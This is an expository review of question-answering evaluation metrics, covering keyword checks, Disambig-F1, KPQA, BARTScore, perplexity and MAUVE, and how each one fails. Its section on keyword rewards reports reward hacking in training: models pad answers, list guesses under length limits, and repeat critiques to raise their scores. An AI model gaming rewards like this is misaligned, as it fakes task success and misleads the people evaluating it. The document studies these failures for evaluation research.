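STR-EM tests whether a keyword answer appears somewhere in the text, not whether the text uses it to answer the right question. One question in ASQA is who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, and its listed interpretations are the 2017 race (won by Rick Kriseman), the 2013 race (Kriseman again) and the 2009 race (Bill Foster). The language model T5 wrote that Kriseman won in 2016, when there was no election, and that Rick Baker won in 2017. It then wrote that Kriseman defeated Baker in 2017. The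 answer never mentions 2013, but it contains "Rick Kriseman", so STR-EM gives it credit for two of the three interpretations.

Stelmakh and colleagues therefore propose a second score, Disambig-F1. It uses a reading model, a language model trained to find the answer to a question in a passage. Theirs is RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD 2.0. For each interpretation:

1. The reading model receives the system's long answer and an unambiguous version of the question, such as "Who won the 2013 mayor race in St. Petersburg, Florida?"
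2. It extracts a short answer from the text.
3. A program normalises this answer and compares it with the keyword answer by token F1.

The program averages the results over the interpretations of each question, and then over all questions. If there are *N* questions, question *k* has *n*ₖ interpretations, and *ŷ* and *y* are the extracted answer and the keyword answer, then:

- Disambig-F1 = (1/*N*) × Σₖ [(1/*n*ₖ) × Σᵢ F1(*ŷ*ₖᵢ, *y*ₖᵢ)]

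Token F1 works better on short answers like these than on whole sentences, but it still gives some undeserved credit. If the reading model extracted "Rick Baker" when the keyword answer was "Rick Kriseman", the answer would score 0.5 because the first names match.

This method needs more annotation than STR-EM because someone has to write a clear question for each interpretation. AmbigQA also had such questions. But the method is harder to cheat. A system can get a high STR-EM score by listing every likely name without context, but Stelmakh and colleagues argue that such a list would make the reading model less accurate and so lower Disambig-F1.

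Without knowing who or what had written each answer, the researchers also checked by hand how many of the clear questions a reader could answer correctly from the text. This check covered 45 questions, while the automatic scores are mostly from the full development set of 948. All results are percentages.

| Source of the answers | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 from memory | 10.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
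| T5 with one retrieved passage | 33.6 | 21.2 | 25.7 |
| T5 with five retrieved passages | 41.0 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| The top retrieved passage, unedited | 45.0 | 25.8 | 36.1 |
| People who searched for themselves | 51.8 | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| People who saw the keyword answers | 98.4 | 77.4 | 94.3 |

STR-EM is too high for all four automatic sources, by 13 points for T5 with five passages. Disambig-F1 is too low in every row, especially for the human answers. People who had seen the keyword answers included 98.4% of them in their texts, but the reading model scored only 77.4% on these texts. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that the long answers differ from the texts the model was trained on, and that the other names and dates in each answer cause it to make errors.

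STR-EM, the simpler score, ranks the sources at least as well as Disambig-F1. It puts all six in the same order as the human check, while Disambig-F1 reverses two that it scores almost equally, the unedited passage and T5 with five passages. Stelmakh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between Disambig-F1 and the human check, against 0.72 for ROUGE-L. The averages in the table give about 0.99 for STR-EM too. Correlations this high are easy to get with only six sources, one of them far ahead of the rest. Still, the results don't show that the reading model improves the ranking when nobody is trying to cheat.

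Neither score directly penalises length or false additions. The unedited passage averaged 197 words, about three times as long as a human answer, and did well on STR-EM partly because of its length. ASQA uses a separate ROUGE-L score to penalise padding and combines it with Disambig-F1 into one number.

### Learned keyword weights

All the checks so far need keyword answers. In *KPQA*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict which words in an answer matter, so nobody has to mark them for each new question. The model is based on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa.

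The model was trained on datasets such as SQuAD, in which people had marked the answer to each question in a passage. It learned to pick out the words of the marked answer from the sentence containing them, given the question. When scoring a new answer, it weights each word by how likely that word is to be part of the answer to the question.

These weights can go into existing overlap metrics. For BLEU-1 without its brevity penalty, which is just the precision of single words, the change is:

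- Weighted precision = total weight of the answer's words that are in the reference ÷ total weight of all the answer's words

Suppose that in "The dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque is white", the model gives "white" a weight of 0.92 and each of the other eight words a weight of 0.01. Ordinary precision is 8/9, or 0.89. Weighted precision is only 0.08, the combined weight of the eight matching words. In "It is blue", if "blue" has a weight of 0.98 and the other words 0.01 each, weighted precision is 0.99.

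Lee and colleagues give an example from MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions. The reference answer said that a hypothesis test involves four steps, and a system answered seven. BLEU-1 scored the system's answer 0.78, the weighted version scored it 0.06, and the average human rating was also 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test the method more widely, the researchers collected human ratings of correctness for 1,000 answers from MS MARCO and 1,000 from AVSD, which has questions about videos. Crowdworkers rated each answer from 1 to 5, and about seven ratings per answer remained after the researchers removed outliers. The researchers also used ratings that Chen and colleagues had collected for NarrativeQA and SemEval. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each metric and the human ratings. BERTScore compares words by meaning, using numbers that BERT computes for each word in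 its context.

| Metric | MS MARCO | AVSD | NarrativeQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| BLEU-1 with KPQA weights | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE-L with KPQA weights | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore with KPQA weights | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The gains are largest on MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences averaging about 17 words. They are small or absent on NarrativeQA, where answers average fewer than five words and most of those words matter. This fits the idea that the weights help by discounting words that don't carry the answer.

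Part of the gain on MS MARCO comes from training on questions from another part of the same dataset. When Lee and colleagues left those questions out, the correlation for weighted ROUGE-L fell from 0.70 to 0.60, still nearly twice that of ordinary ROUGE-L. Hiding the question from the model lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.67. Apparently the model can often guess which words matter from the answer alone, perhaps because numbers and names stand out.

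They also tested whether the metrics could pick the better of two answers to the same question, using only pairs whose ratings differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. On the 93 such pairs from MS MARCO, ROUGE-L agreed with the human ratings 61% of the time, and the weighted version 76%. That is a real improvement, but the weighted version still got about a quarter of these easy cases wrong.

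Some errors came from the weights. Lee and colleagues examined 100 answers on which weighted BERTScore and the human ratings differed most. In ten, the model had put too much weight on a unit such as "million" or "years". In another 17, the question required a description and the model chose its key words badly. Such questions often have no short keyword answer, which is as much a problem for human annotators as for a model.

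KPQA doesn't require keyword answers, but it still needs a full reference answer for each question. Its scores are also harder to interpret. A score of 0 from WebQA's check means that "blue" was missing, whereas a KPQA score of 0.4 depends on weights that nobody set by hand.

### Slot error rate in dialogue systems

Some dialogue systems don't need keyword answers from annotators because the required content is already in the input. A restaurant assistant, for example, may have one component that decides what to tell the user and another that puts it into words. The second component receives a list of slots with values, such as:

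- name: Golden Wok
- food: Chinese
- price: cheap

Its sentence should express all three values and add no others. Developers measure this with the slot error rate:

- Slot error rate = (missing slots + extra slots) ÷ slots in the input

"Golden Wok serves Chinese food in the city centre" leaves out the price and adds a location. Its slot error rate is (1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 1 if a sentence adds enough extra slots.

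Unlike recall, this score penalises false additions. To find them, the program needs a list of each slot's possible values, which serves the same purpose as WebQA's answer domains. A restaurant assistant has such a list because its database covers a fixed set of cuisines, areas and price ranges.

Developers still have to account for different wordings of the same fact. A program that looks for "cheap" will miss "inexpensive" unless someone has listed it as an alias. Yes/no slots are harder, since "children allowed: no" might be written as "better for a night without the kids", which contains none of the slot's words.

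To use the method for question answering, someone has to supply the facts that the answer should contain. A restaurant assistant's input already includes the values that its sentence must express, but a question about the colour of a mosque's dome doesn't include the colour.

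## How keyword checks fail

A keyword check can reject a correct answer that lacks the keyword or accept a wrong answer that contains it, because it tests wording rather than correctness. Changes that reduce one kind of error often increase the other.

### Right answers marked wrong

In every row of this table, a program that searches for the whole keyword answer rejects a right answer.

| Cause | Question | Keyword answer | Right answer |
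|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | What is parked outside the station? | a car | an automobile |
| Missing alias | What was Beijing's earlier name? | Peking | Jicheng |
| Level of detail | When did the US flag get its 50th star? | July 4, 1960 | 1960 |
| Number format | How many years after the first jet airliner did the Boeing 727 appear? | 12 years | twelve years |
| Outdated keyword answer | When does the next episode of *iZombie* air? | February 26, 2018 | May 7, 2018 |
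| Wrong keyword answer | What is the largest ethnic group in Mexico? | K'iche | Mestizos |
| Yes/no question | Are the dinosaurs behind a rail in both museums? | yes | Both museums keep them behind a rail |

The questions about Beijing, the flag, *iZombie* and Mexico come from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), which measures how often such errors occur. The airliner and dinosaur questions come from WebQA, but their answers are made up.

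Some of these errors depend on which wording the annotator stored. If the keyword answer is "1960", the response "July 4, 1960" passes because it contains the keyword, but if the keyword answer is "July 4, 1960", the response "1960" fails. This is a good reason to keep keyword answers short, as WebQA does.

Scoring word by word makes the errors smaller but can give right and wrong answers the same score. Under WebQA's recall rule, if the keyword answer is "12 years", the correct answer "twelve years" gets 0.5 unless the program converts number words. The wrong answer "13 years" also gets 0.5, because it contains "years".

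### Exact match compared with human marking

Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 random questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with short keyword answers, and gathered answers from 12 systems. Ten of the systems date from 2020 to 2022, look up passages in Wikipedia and give short answers. The other two were versions of the same setup, in which the language model InstructGPT answered from memory. One version was given only the question, and the other was also given 64 sample questions with their answers.

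The researchers scored the answers by exact match and then by hand. Two of them read all 1,490 different answers without knowing which system wrote each one, and could use a search engine to check. They disagreed on 202 answers, mostly to questions that are ambiguous, ask for a list or depend on the date. A third person settled the disagreements.

The table shows seven of the 12 systems, with their ranks in brackets.

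| System | Exact match | Human marking |
|---|---|---|
| EMDR² | 53.2% (1) | 73.1% (2=) |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% (2) | 71.4% (4=) |
| EviGen | 51.8% (3) | 67.1% (8) |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% (4=) | 73.1% (2=) |
| DPR | 45.9% (10) | 58.8% (12) |
| InstructGPT with samples | 33.9% (11) | 75.8% (1) |
| InstructGPT without samples | 12.6% (12) | 71.4% (4=) |

Human marking raised scores by an average of 24 points over exact match, and InstructGPT's by far more. InstructGPT with samples rose from eleventh place to first. The samples seem to have taught it mostly how to phrase an answer, since they added 21 points under exact match but only 4 under human marking.

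InstructGPT also accounts for most of the disagreement about rank. Among the ten older systems, exact match put 36 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the human marks. With both InstructGPT entries included, the order matched for only 39 of 66 pairs. Exact match can therefore be a fair way to compare systems that phrase their answers similarly, even when all their scores are too low.

These figures overstate the problem for keyword checks, which are less strict than exact match. Exact match rejected 493 answers that the markers accepted. About 50 of them contained the keyword answer in a longer sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". A keyword check would have accepted those, and probably some of the 11% that differed only by a word or two, such as "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". Most of the rest would probably still fail. About 21% of the rejected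 answers were for list-style questions, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly. Another 15% were more or less detailed than the keyword answer, and for 14% the question was ambiguous or the keyword answer was wrong.

Exact match is also unreliable for newer models. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, marked 1,288 answers from eight models by hand. The correlation with these human marks was only 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1 with a pass mark of 0.5. The researchers started with 200 questions but dropped 39 because the keyword answer was wrong.

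The 0.22 is probably too low. One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, matched the keyword answer on none of the sampled questions but on 61% of the full set from Quoref, one of the four datasets. Either the sample is far from typical or the calculation contains an error. Ho and colleagues attribute the misses to cases such as "93.5%" for "93.5", which a substring check would accept.

For one type of question, *Inside-Out* (2025) counted 669 sampled answers that matched the reference answer exactly and 2,887 more that a model grader accepted. People checked 135 of those 2,887 and found 129 right. At that rate, exact match missed about four fifths of the right answers.

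The type of answer affects how well string matching works. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, reports correlations of around 0.6 to 0.8 between string-overlap metrics and human marks. Many of its answers are names, which leave less room for paraphrase.

### Alias lists and corrected keyword answers

Storing more accepted answers for each question only partly solves the problem. Kamalloo and colleagues added every answer that their markers had accepted. This corrects the scores of those 12 systems, but the next system will word correct answers in new ways.

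Most questions don't have an alias list. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) audited 169,615 training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. Fewer than 5% had more than one accepted answer, and all of those came from Natural Questions.

Annotators can cover many spellings with a regular expression, such as a pattern that accepts both "s block" and "s-block". Kamalloo and colleagues tried this with seven of their systems on 444 older questions that came with such patterns. The scores averaged 9.9 points below the human marks, a much smaller gap than the 24 points on Natural Questions. The questions and the set of systems differ, so the patterns may not account for all of the improvement. The scores also ranked the systems in the same order as the human marks, except for the two InstructGPT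 entries.

Under pattern matching, a hand-engineered system from 2002 scored 88.1%, higher than all seven modern systems. Under human marking, both InstructGPT entries beat it by two or three points. But the markers apparently reread only the modern systems' answers, so the older system could not benefit from the same leniency.

Patterns don't help when the keyword answer is wrong or out of date. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes how researchers corrected by hand a benchmark whose questions have several answers. Some stored answers lacked good evidence, and some right answers were missing. The researchers pooled the stored answers with the tested systems' answers and sorted each one into "match", "no match" or "debatable". A right answer that no system proposed can still be missing after this, and someone has to decide what to do with the debatable ones.

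Yes/no questions are harder to repair because many different statements can mean "yes". *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* reports a search of HotpotQA's supporting passages for each keyword answer. The keyword answer was missing for only 34 of 84,966 ordinary questions, but for about 3,200 of the 5,481 yes/no questions, because the reader has to infer the "yes" from facts in the passages. Many of the matches may also have been accidental, since a substring search finds "no" in "known" and "north". A benchmark can tell systems to begin with "yes" or "no", but a correct answer that doesn't start that way still fails.

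### Wrong answers marked right

Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer. *CLEV* (2025) compared several scoring methods with human marks and found that when exact match finds a match, people usually agree with it. A keyword check can accept full sentences, but it is more likely to accept wrong answers because it looks for the keyword regardless of the rest of the sentence.

The table uses the earlier mosque question, where the keyword answer is "blue". It shows scores under WebQA's F1 rule, which counts only colour words, and under plain recall.

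| Failure | Answer | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | It is not blue | 1 | 1 |
| Keyword attached to the wrong thing | The sky above the dome is blue | 1 | 1 |
| Hedging | It may be blue, but the picture is unclear | 1 | 1 |
| Hedging between two options | It is either blue or white | 0.67 | 1 |
| Listing candidates | It is blue, white, green, red or gold | 0.33 | 1 |

F1 lowers the score for extra colours, but it can't detect negation because it ignores the word "not". "It is blue, not white" and "It is white, not blue" contain the same colour words, so both get 0.67. In a real case, the T5 answer about St. Petersburg got credit for naming Rick Kriseman, even though it linked him to an election that never took place.

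Short keyword answers also produce accidental matches. In the audit of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, about 16% of questions had an accepted answer of four characters or fewer, and 3% had an accepted answer of one or two characters. A substring search finds "12" in "1912", and even a whole-word search finds it in "12 March".

Chang and colleagues concede that comparison questions, which name the possible answers, remain a problem for their metric. One such question is whether a castle is visible behind the Oktoberfest in Domplatz, Austria, or behind the Tanabata festival in Hiratsuka, Japan. If the keyword is the correct answer, "Oktoberfest", then the wrong answer "The castle is behind the Tanabata festival, not the Oktoberfest" gets full marks, because WebQA scores these questions by recall. Scoring by precision would not solve this, since a good answer can also name both festivals to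 compare them.

This affects 981 of the 3,464 image questions in the test set. One of the tested systems scored 49% on these questions without seeing any sources, compared with 4% on colour questions. Either repeating both options or guessing one of them would produce a high score, so the 49% doesn't show how much the scoring rule contributed.

### Answer domains, precision and length limits

An answer domain lets a program count wrong colours without counting harmless words, but some colour words are harmless too. If the question is about the flag on the White Tower, the correct answer "The flag on the White Tower is red" gets an F1 of 0.67 instead of 1, because the program counts "White", which is repeated from the question, as a wrong colour.

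The domain can also be too small. WebQA builds its list of colours from the keyword answers to all its colour questions. If none of those answers includes "mauve", the program ignores that word, and "The dome is blue and mauve" gets full marks when the correct answer is "blue".

For questions without an answer domain, Chang and colleagues rely on the fluency score to penalise a long list of guesses.

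Another option is to limit where the keyword may appear. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) accepts it only in the first 50 tokens of an answer. This check generally gave lower scores than a model grader, but both methods led to the same conclusions about which approach worked better. The limit prevents a system from raising its score by writing longer answers. However, it also rejects an answer if an opening explanation pushes the keyword past the limit, and 50 tokens still leave room for a long list of colours.

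### Longer answers and recall

When a check measures recall, adding a sentence to an answer can raise its score but never lower it. In ASQA, Stelmakh and colleagues scored both the top retrieved passage, copied whole, and the answer T5 wrote from it. The last two rows of the table come from human judgements on 45 questions.

| | Whole passage | T5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 197 | 63 |
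| STR-EM | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| Interpretations answered, by human check | 36.1% | 25.7% |
| Overall human rating | 37.8% | 41.1% |

For the overall rating, the researchers compared answers in pairs and gave one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The passages earned 17 points out of 45 and T5's answers earned 18.5, so there was no clear preference.

The human check confirms that the passages contain more of the answers, as their STR-EM scores indicate. However, STR-EM gives no weight to the other 134 words a reader has to get through, which do affect the overall rating.

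Longer answers score higher only when the added text is relevant. A fake system that repeated the question eight times averaged 72 words and had an STR-EM of 1.2. But when Stelmakh and colleagues pasted together the top five passages, the result had a Disambig-F1 of 44.8, higher than the 39.0 for people who searched and wrote their own answers. Extracting the answers with a reading model, as Disambig-F1 does, therefore doesn't remove the advantage of length either.

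### Keyword recall as a training reward

Developers also use keyword checks as training rewards, as *BLEUBERI* did with BLEU. An error in the check then does more damage, because the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. For ASQA, the reward for correctness was:

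- Reward = 0.2 × (keyword answers found − keyword answers missing)

An answer that contains two of three keyword answers scores 0.2 × (2 − 1), or 0.2. Wrong names don't lower the score. On QAMPARI, as under recall-5, neither do missing answers once the model has found five.

Two further rewards checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence and whether each citation was relevant. The model wrote several continuations at each sentence, a program kept the ones with the highest total reward, and the researchers trained the model on the best complete answers.

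They then repeated the training with the correctness reward alone.

| | ASQA, all rewards | ASQA, correctness only | QAMPARI, all rewards | QAMPARI, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword recall | 40.2% | 41.3% | 17.5% | 23.1% |
| Precision | not measured | not measured | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| Statements supported by citations | 77.7% | 49.5% | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Length in tokens | 51.3 | 56.3 | 11.2 | 15.3 |

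Huang and colleagues conclude that the model wrote longer answers to capture more keywords. The QAMPARI results support this. The ASQA results are less clear, because answers from a model trained only on the citation rewards also grew to 55.9 tokens.

The researchers measured precision on QAMPARI to check whether the model was "blindly making more guesses". Precision fell only slightly although the answers became 36% longer, so the model wasn't guessing blindly. If the number of items grew at the same rate, roughly one in nine of the extra items was right, compared with one in five before.

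Precision was reported but wasn't part of the reward, so it could reveal guessing but not discourage it. The citation rewards probably discouraged some guessing, since every extra item needed a passage to support it. ASQA had no precision figure because a program can't easily count the separate answers in a paragraph.

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) saw more obvious padding in *MaskSearch*, where they trained a model to search before answering and rewarded it for token recall. The model learned to add large amounts of irrelevant information. They then added a length penalty, which starts once an answer is more than eight times as long as the reference and takes off 0.2 for each further doubling, up to 0.8. The answers became much shorter, but the model started listing candidate answers within the limit. If the reference is a two-word name, the model can write 16 words without penalty, which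 is enough for eight such names.

In the end, Wu and colleagues used a model grader as the reward and report much better results. They measured those results with a grader of the same family and size, apparently the same model, which favours the model trained to score well with it. Model graders also make mistakes with lists, such as one in *ReCoQA* (2026) that accepted a plain list as the answer to "how many" questions.

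Token F1 is the more common fix. *ZeroSearch* (2025) adopted it after a model learned to write very long answers because they were more likely to include the right one. The earlier reward was called exact match, but it must have accepted longer answers, or padding would not have helped. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards on the same model. The table gives the share of answers that contained the keyword answer, averaged over three datasets.

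| Reward in training | Answers containing the keyword answer |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 39.7% |
| Substring check | 59.5% |
| Token F1 | 60.6% |

The model trained with the substring check as its reward often surrounded the right answer with extra text, but it scored only about one point below the model trained on F1. The model trained on exact match did far worse. A reward that rejects most right answers gives a model little to learn from, and Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended answers.

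Models can also exploit F1. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that resemble human ones. When the reward was recall, the model wrote too many critiques. With an F1-based reward and longer training, it began to repeat identical critiques, so the researchers had to add a check for repetition.

Synonyms can create a similar loophole. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports on a model that names the emotions it recognises. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words could only raise the score, and the model produced long lists. The fix was a penalty that grows the further the list exceeds the reference in length.

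F1 works in these search systems because the scoring program can separate the answer from the rest of the text. The model in *R1-Searcher* can reason at any length before writing a short final answer between two markers. *GRASP* (2026) scores only the last such answer, so a model can't submit several and keep the best. In WebQA the answer is part of a full sentence, so a program can't separate it this way. A benchmark could ask for a sentence and a separate short answer, but a system might then write "blue" in one and "white" in the other.

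## How fluency is scored, and what the scores measure

A keyword check gives full marks to "Blue the of mosque dome is". The fluency score is supposed to catch answers like this, and the table lists four common ways to compute it.

| Method | What it needs besides the answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | a reference answer | how probable the answer is, given the reference |
| Perplexity | nothing | how predictable the wording is |
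| MAUVE | many answers and many human texts | how similar the two collections are |
| Model grader | written instructions | whatever the instructions describe |

### BARTScore

WebQA uses BARTScore, a metric that Yuan, Neubig and Liu introduced in *BARTScore* (2021). It relies on BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another. To score an answer, a program supplies both texts and looks up the probabilities that BART assigns to the second one:

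1. BART reads the reference answer.
2. For each token of the system's answer, BART computes a probability, given the reference and the tokens so far.
3. The program takes the logarithm of each probability and averages the results.

With *r* for the reference, *c* for the system's answer and *m* for the number of tokens in it, the formula is:

- BARTScore(*r*, *c*) = (1/*m*) × Σₜ log p(*c*ₜ | *c*₁ … *c*ₜ₋₁, *r*)

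Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms are zero or negative, and a score closer to zero is better. The published program *bart_score.py* divides by *m*, which keeps long answers from scoring worse just because they have more tokens. For example, if BART reads "This is interesting." and the program scores "This is fun.", the result is −2.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% per token.

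The score's meaning depends on which text BART reads. WebQA uses the probability of the answer given the reference, which Yuan and colleagues call "precision". But when they compared BARTScore with human fluency ratings, BART read the source document instead of a reference, so their results don't directly support WebQA's use of the metric.

The comparison used news summaries from two collections, SummEval and Newsroom. The table gives the Spearman correlations for a version of BART trained on news summaries.

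| Human rating | SummEval | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.38 | not tested |
| Informativeness | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | not tested | 0.57 |

BARTScore tracked fluency much better than ROUGE-L, which scored 0.11 on SummEval and 0.07 on Newsroom. BARTScore's Newsroom figures are probably high because the collection covers only seven systems, whose quality is easy to tell apart. But BARTScore tracked the other ratings about as closely as fluency, so a high score indicates that a summary is good overall, not specifically that it is fluent.

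In another test, the same version of BART picked the factually correct one of two summary sentences 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for people. That is a good result for a general measure of quality, but a score meant only for fluency should not be able to tell which sentence is factually correct.

### WebQA's fluency formula

Raw BARTScores don't fall between 0 and 1, so Chang and colleagues adjust them in three steps:

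1. Divide the answer's BARTScore by the score the reference gets when BART has just read that same reference.
2. Cap the result at 1.
3. Do this for every reference and keep the highest result.

With *R* for the set of references, the formula in the paper is:

- FL(*c*, *R*) = max over *r* in *R* of min(1, BARTScore(*r*, *c*) ÷ BARTScore(*r*, *r*))

As printed, this formula rewards worse answers because both scores are negative. Suppose the reference gets −1.2 for itself and an answer gets −2.0. The ratio is 1.67, which the cap reduces to 1. A much worse answer that gets −6.0 has a ratio of 5, which the cap also reduces to 1.

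Later papers correct this in two different ways. *MMRAG-RFT* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes the same ratio in the training reward for a WebQA system, but first takes exponentials to turn the log-probabilities back into probabilities. The example becomes exp(−2.0) ÷ exp(−1.2) = exp(−0.8), or 0.45. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025), on assistants for chip-design software, keeps the logarithms and inverts the ratio, which gives 1.2 ÷ 2.0, or 0.60.

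| Answer's BARTScore | As printed | With exponentials | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2, same as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2.0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| −6.0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The fluency scores that Chang and colleagues report can't come from the printed formula. An answer is almost always less probable than an exact copy of the reference, so the formula would give nearly every answer a 1 and every system a score close to 100, but the reported scores range from 34.2 to 57.1. The scoring program presumably uses a corrected formula, perhaps the one with exponentials, but we can't tell which from the paper.

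Anyone who reimplements the metric from the paper also has to choose a version of BART, and the choice affects the results. On SummEval, the correlation with human fluency ratings was 0.25 for plain BART, 0.36 after training on news summaries, and 0.38 after further training on paraphrases.

### WebQA's score as a measure of likeness

Some of the reasons Chang and colleagues give for choosing BARTScore have little to do with fluency. They say it penalises scrambled word order, as a fluency score should. But they also say it prioritises agreement in meaning and tolerates misplaced function words such as "of" and "the", although misplacing those words makes a sentence less fluent. They add that it distinguishes colours better than BERTScore, which treats all colours as nearly identical. The choice of colour doesn't affect fluency, since "The dome is white" reads as well as "The dome is blue".

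Suppose the reference is again "The dome of the Isfahan Royal Mosque is blue", and, to use invented probabilities, BART gives each word copied from it 0.8 but gives "white" only 0.01. With exponentials, the same sentence with "white" in place of "blue" gets a fluency score of (0.01 ÷ 0.8)^(1/9), or 0.61, because of one wrong fact. If the words of "It is blue" have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.7, that answer scores 0.24. The correct answer scores lower even though both are perfectly fluent.

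The published results also suggest that the score measures similarity to the reference. The table shows averages on the test set. "Correct sources" means the system received the right texts and images without having to find them.

| Who or what answered | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VLP, question only | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| VLP, correct sources | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| PICa, question only | 47.6 | 43.4 |
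| PICa, correct sources | 57.1 | 61.6 |
| People | 55.1 | 94.3 |

VLP is a fairly small model that Chang and colleagues trained on WebQA. PICa gives GPT-3, a much larger language model, up to eight example questions with answers from the training set, and replaces each image with a text description.

PICa's answers scored slightly higher than the human ones, possibly because Chang and colleagues scored each human answer against the other people's answers to the same question, which left one fewer reference to match. PICa's examples may also have shown it how WebQA answers are usually phrased. People scored only 55.1 because two people rarely word an answer the same way, not because they had one fewer reference. Poor English isn't a plausible cause either, since the annotators wrote complete sentences for a quality-controlled dataset.

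Access to the sources raised both systems' fluency scores by nearly ten points. The sources probably helped GPT-3 mention the right things, which brought its answers closer to the references. Better grammar is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-3 can write grammatical English without a description of a photograph.

Newer systems score far above people on fluency. Zhao and colleagues list ten WebQA results with fluency scores from 42.6 to 70.8, the highest being their own system's. The correlation between fluency and accuracy across these results is above 0.99. Some correlation is normal because better systems tend to be better at everything, but two separate abilities would be unlikely to rise together this closely. People are a clear exception, with about the same fluency score as SKURG, a 2023 system, but an accuracy of 94.3 compared with SKURG's 57.1.

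Researchers have interpreted the score differently. *RAMQA* (2025) reports a fluency score of 64.1, which is 3.9% higher than the 61.7 of an earlier system, PERQA, and treats this as a sign of "high fluency". The paper that introduced PERQA, *Progressive Evidence Refinement for Open-domain Multimodal Retrieval Question Answering* (2023), describes the score as measuring grammatical and semantic coherence between the answer and the reference. This description is closer to what the formula does, though fluency is normally a property of a single text rather than a pair. A survey, *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), lists BARTScore among the measures of semantic similarity, which seems the most accurate label for its role in WebQA.

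### Perplexity

Perplexity doesn't need a reference. A language model goes through the answer and assigns each word a probability based on the words before it. For an answer of *n* words:

- Perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σₜ log p(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁))

Suppose the three words of "It is blue" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.02. Their product is 0.0008, and the perplexity is (1 ÷ 0.0008)^(1/3), or 10.8. This is the same uncertainty as choosing each word from about 11 equally likely ones. A lower perplexity is a better fluency score.

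*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* lists about a dozen versions of perplexity, and two of the papers it covers called their version "fluency". The versions use different language models, including GPT-2 and a Chinese GPT-2, so their scores aren't comparable.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which only partly matches how well it reads. Scrambled sentences are hard to predict, so they correctly get a poor score. But if a system repeats the same sentence five times, the repetitions are easy to predict, so the score improves even though the text reads badly.

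An answer's predictability also depends on the facts it states. Asked WebQA's question about the bust in Prague, the system wrongly answered that the bust wears a helmet. The right answer was a wreath of flowers, but Chang and colleagues point out that a helmet is more likely to be found on a head. For the same reason, a language model would probably give the wrong answer a better perplexity than the right one.

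Length and rare words cause further problems. The probability of a sentence shrinks with every added word, so raw probability favours short answers. Perplexity partly corrects for this by averaging over the words. However, the first words of a text are hard to predict because they have little context before them, and they make up a larger share of the average in a short answer.

Perplexity needs a separate correction for rare words. Suppose a model gives the last word of "The mosque is in London" a probability of 0.01 and the last word of "The mosque is in Isfahan" a probability of 0.001, and the other words have the same probabilities in both sentences. The sentence about Isfahan then has a 58% higher perplexity, although both sentences are equally well written.

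A measure called SLOR, short for syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for this by subtracting how common each word is in general:

- SLOR = (1/*n*) × [log p(sentence) − Σₜ log f(*w*ₜ)]

Here f(*w*ₜ) is the word's share of all words in a large collection of text. If "London" makes up one word in 100,000 and "Isfahan" one in a million, each is 1,000 times as probable in its sentence as in general, and the two sentences get the same SLOR. In practice, the differences rarely cancel exactly. SLOR also has the same problem with facts, since a common false claim is still more predictable than a surprising true one.

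### MAUVE

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues published in 2021, compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model turns every text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
2. A program sorts all the texts into groups with similar numbers.
3. It counts what share of each collection falls into each group.
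4. It compares the two sets of shares and reduces the difference to a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the collections are distributed identically.

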